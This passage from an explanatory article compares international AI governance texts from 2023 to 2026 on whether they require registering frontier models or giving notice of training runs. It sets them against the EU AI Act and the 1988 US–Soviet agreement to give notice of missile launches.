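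No known text from the summits, the United Nations or the talks between the United States and China calls on governments to register frontier models or to notify anyone of training runs. The table lists the closest provision from each.

| Text or forum | Date | Nearest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration | November 2023 | Encouragement to developers to be open about how they manage risks |
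| Seoul ministerial statement and company commitments | May 2024 | Work on shared risk thresholds; voluntary disclosure to governments |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | Created August 2025 | Scientific assessment and discussion |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | None |
| Shanghai chair's statement | July 2026 | A call for stronger safeguards for frontier models |
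| US–China agreement | September 2026 | A channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen meeting, by Bessent's account | November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions |

The EU's AI Act is the exception among official texts that apply across borders, because developers notify the European Commission, which acts for all 27 member countries. But those countries already shared a market, a court and a body of law before they agreed on the Act.

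The United States and China have none of these, and the Cold War offers a closer parallel. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1988 they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. They did this without an international body, a trade penalty or revealing how the missiles worked. Each side could also detect the other's launches with its own satellites and radar, but neither Washington nor Beijing can detect the start of a training run as reliably.
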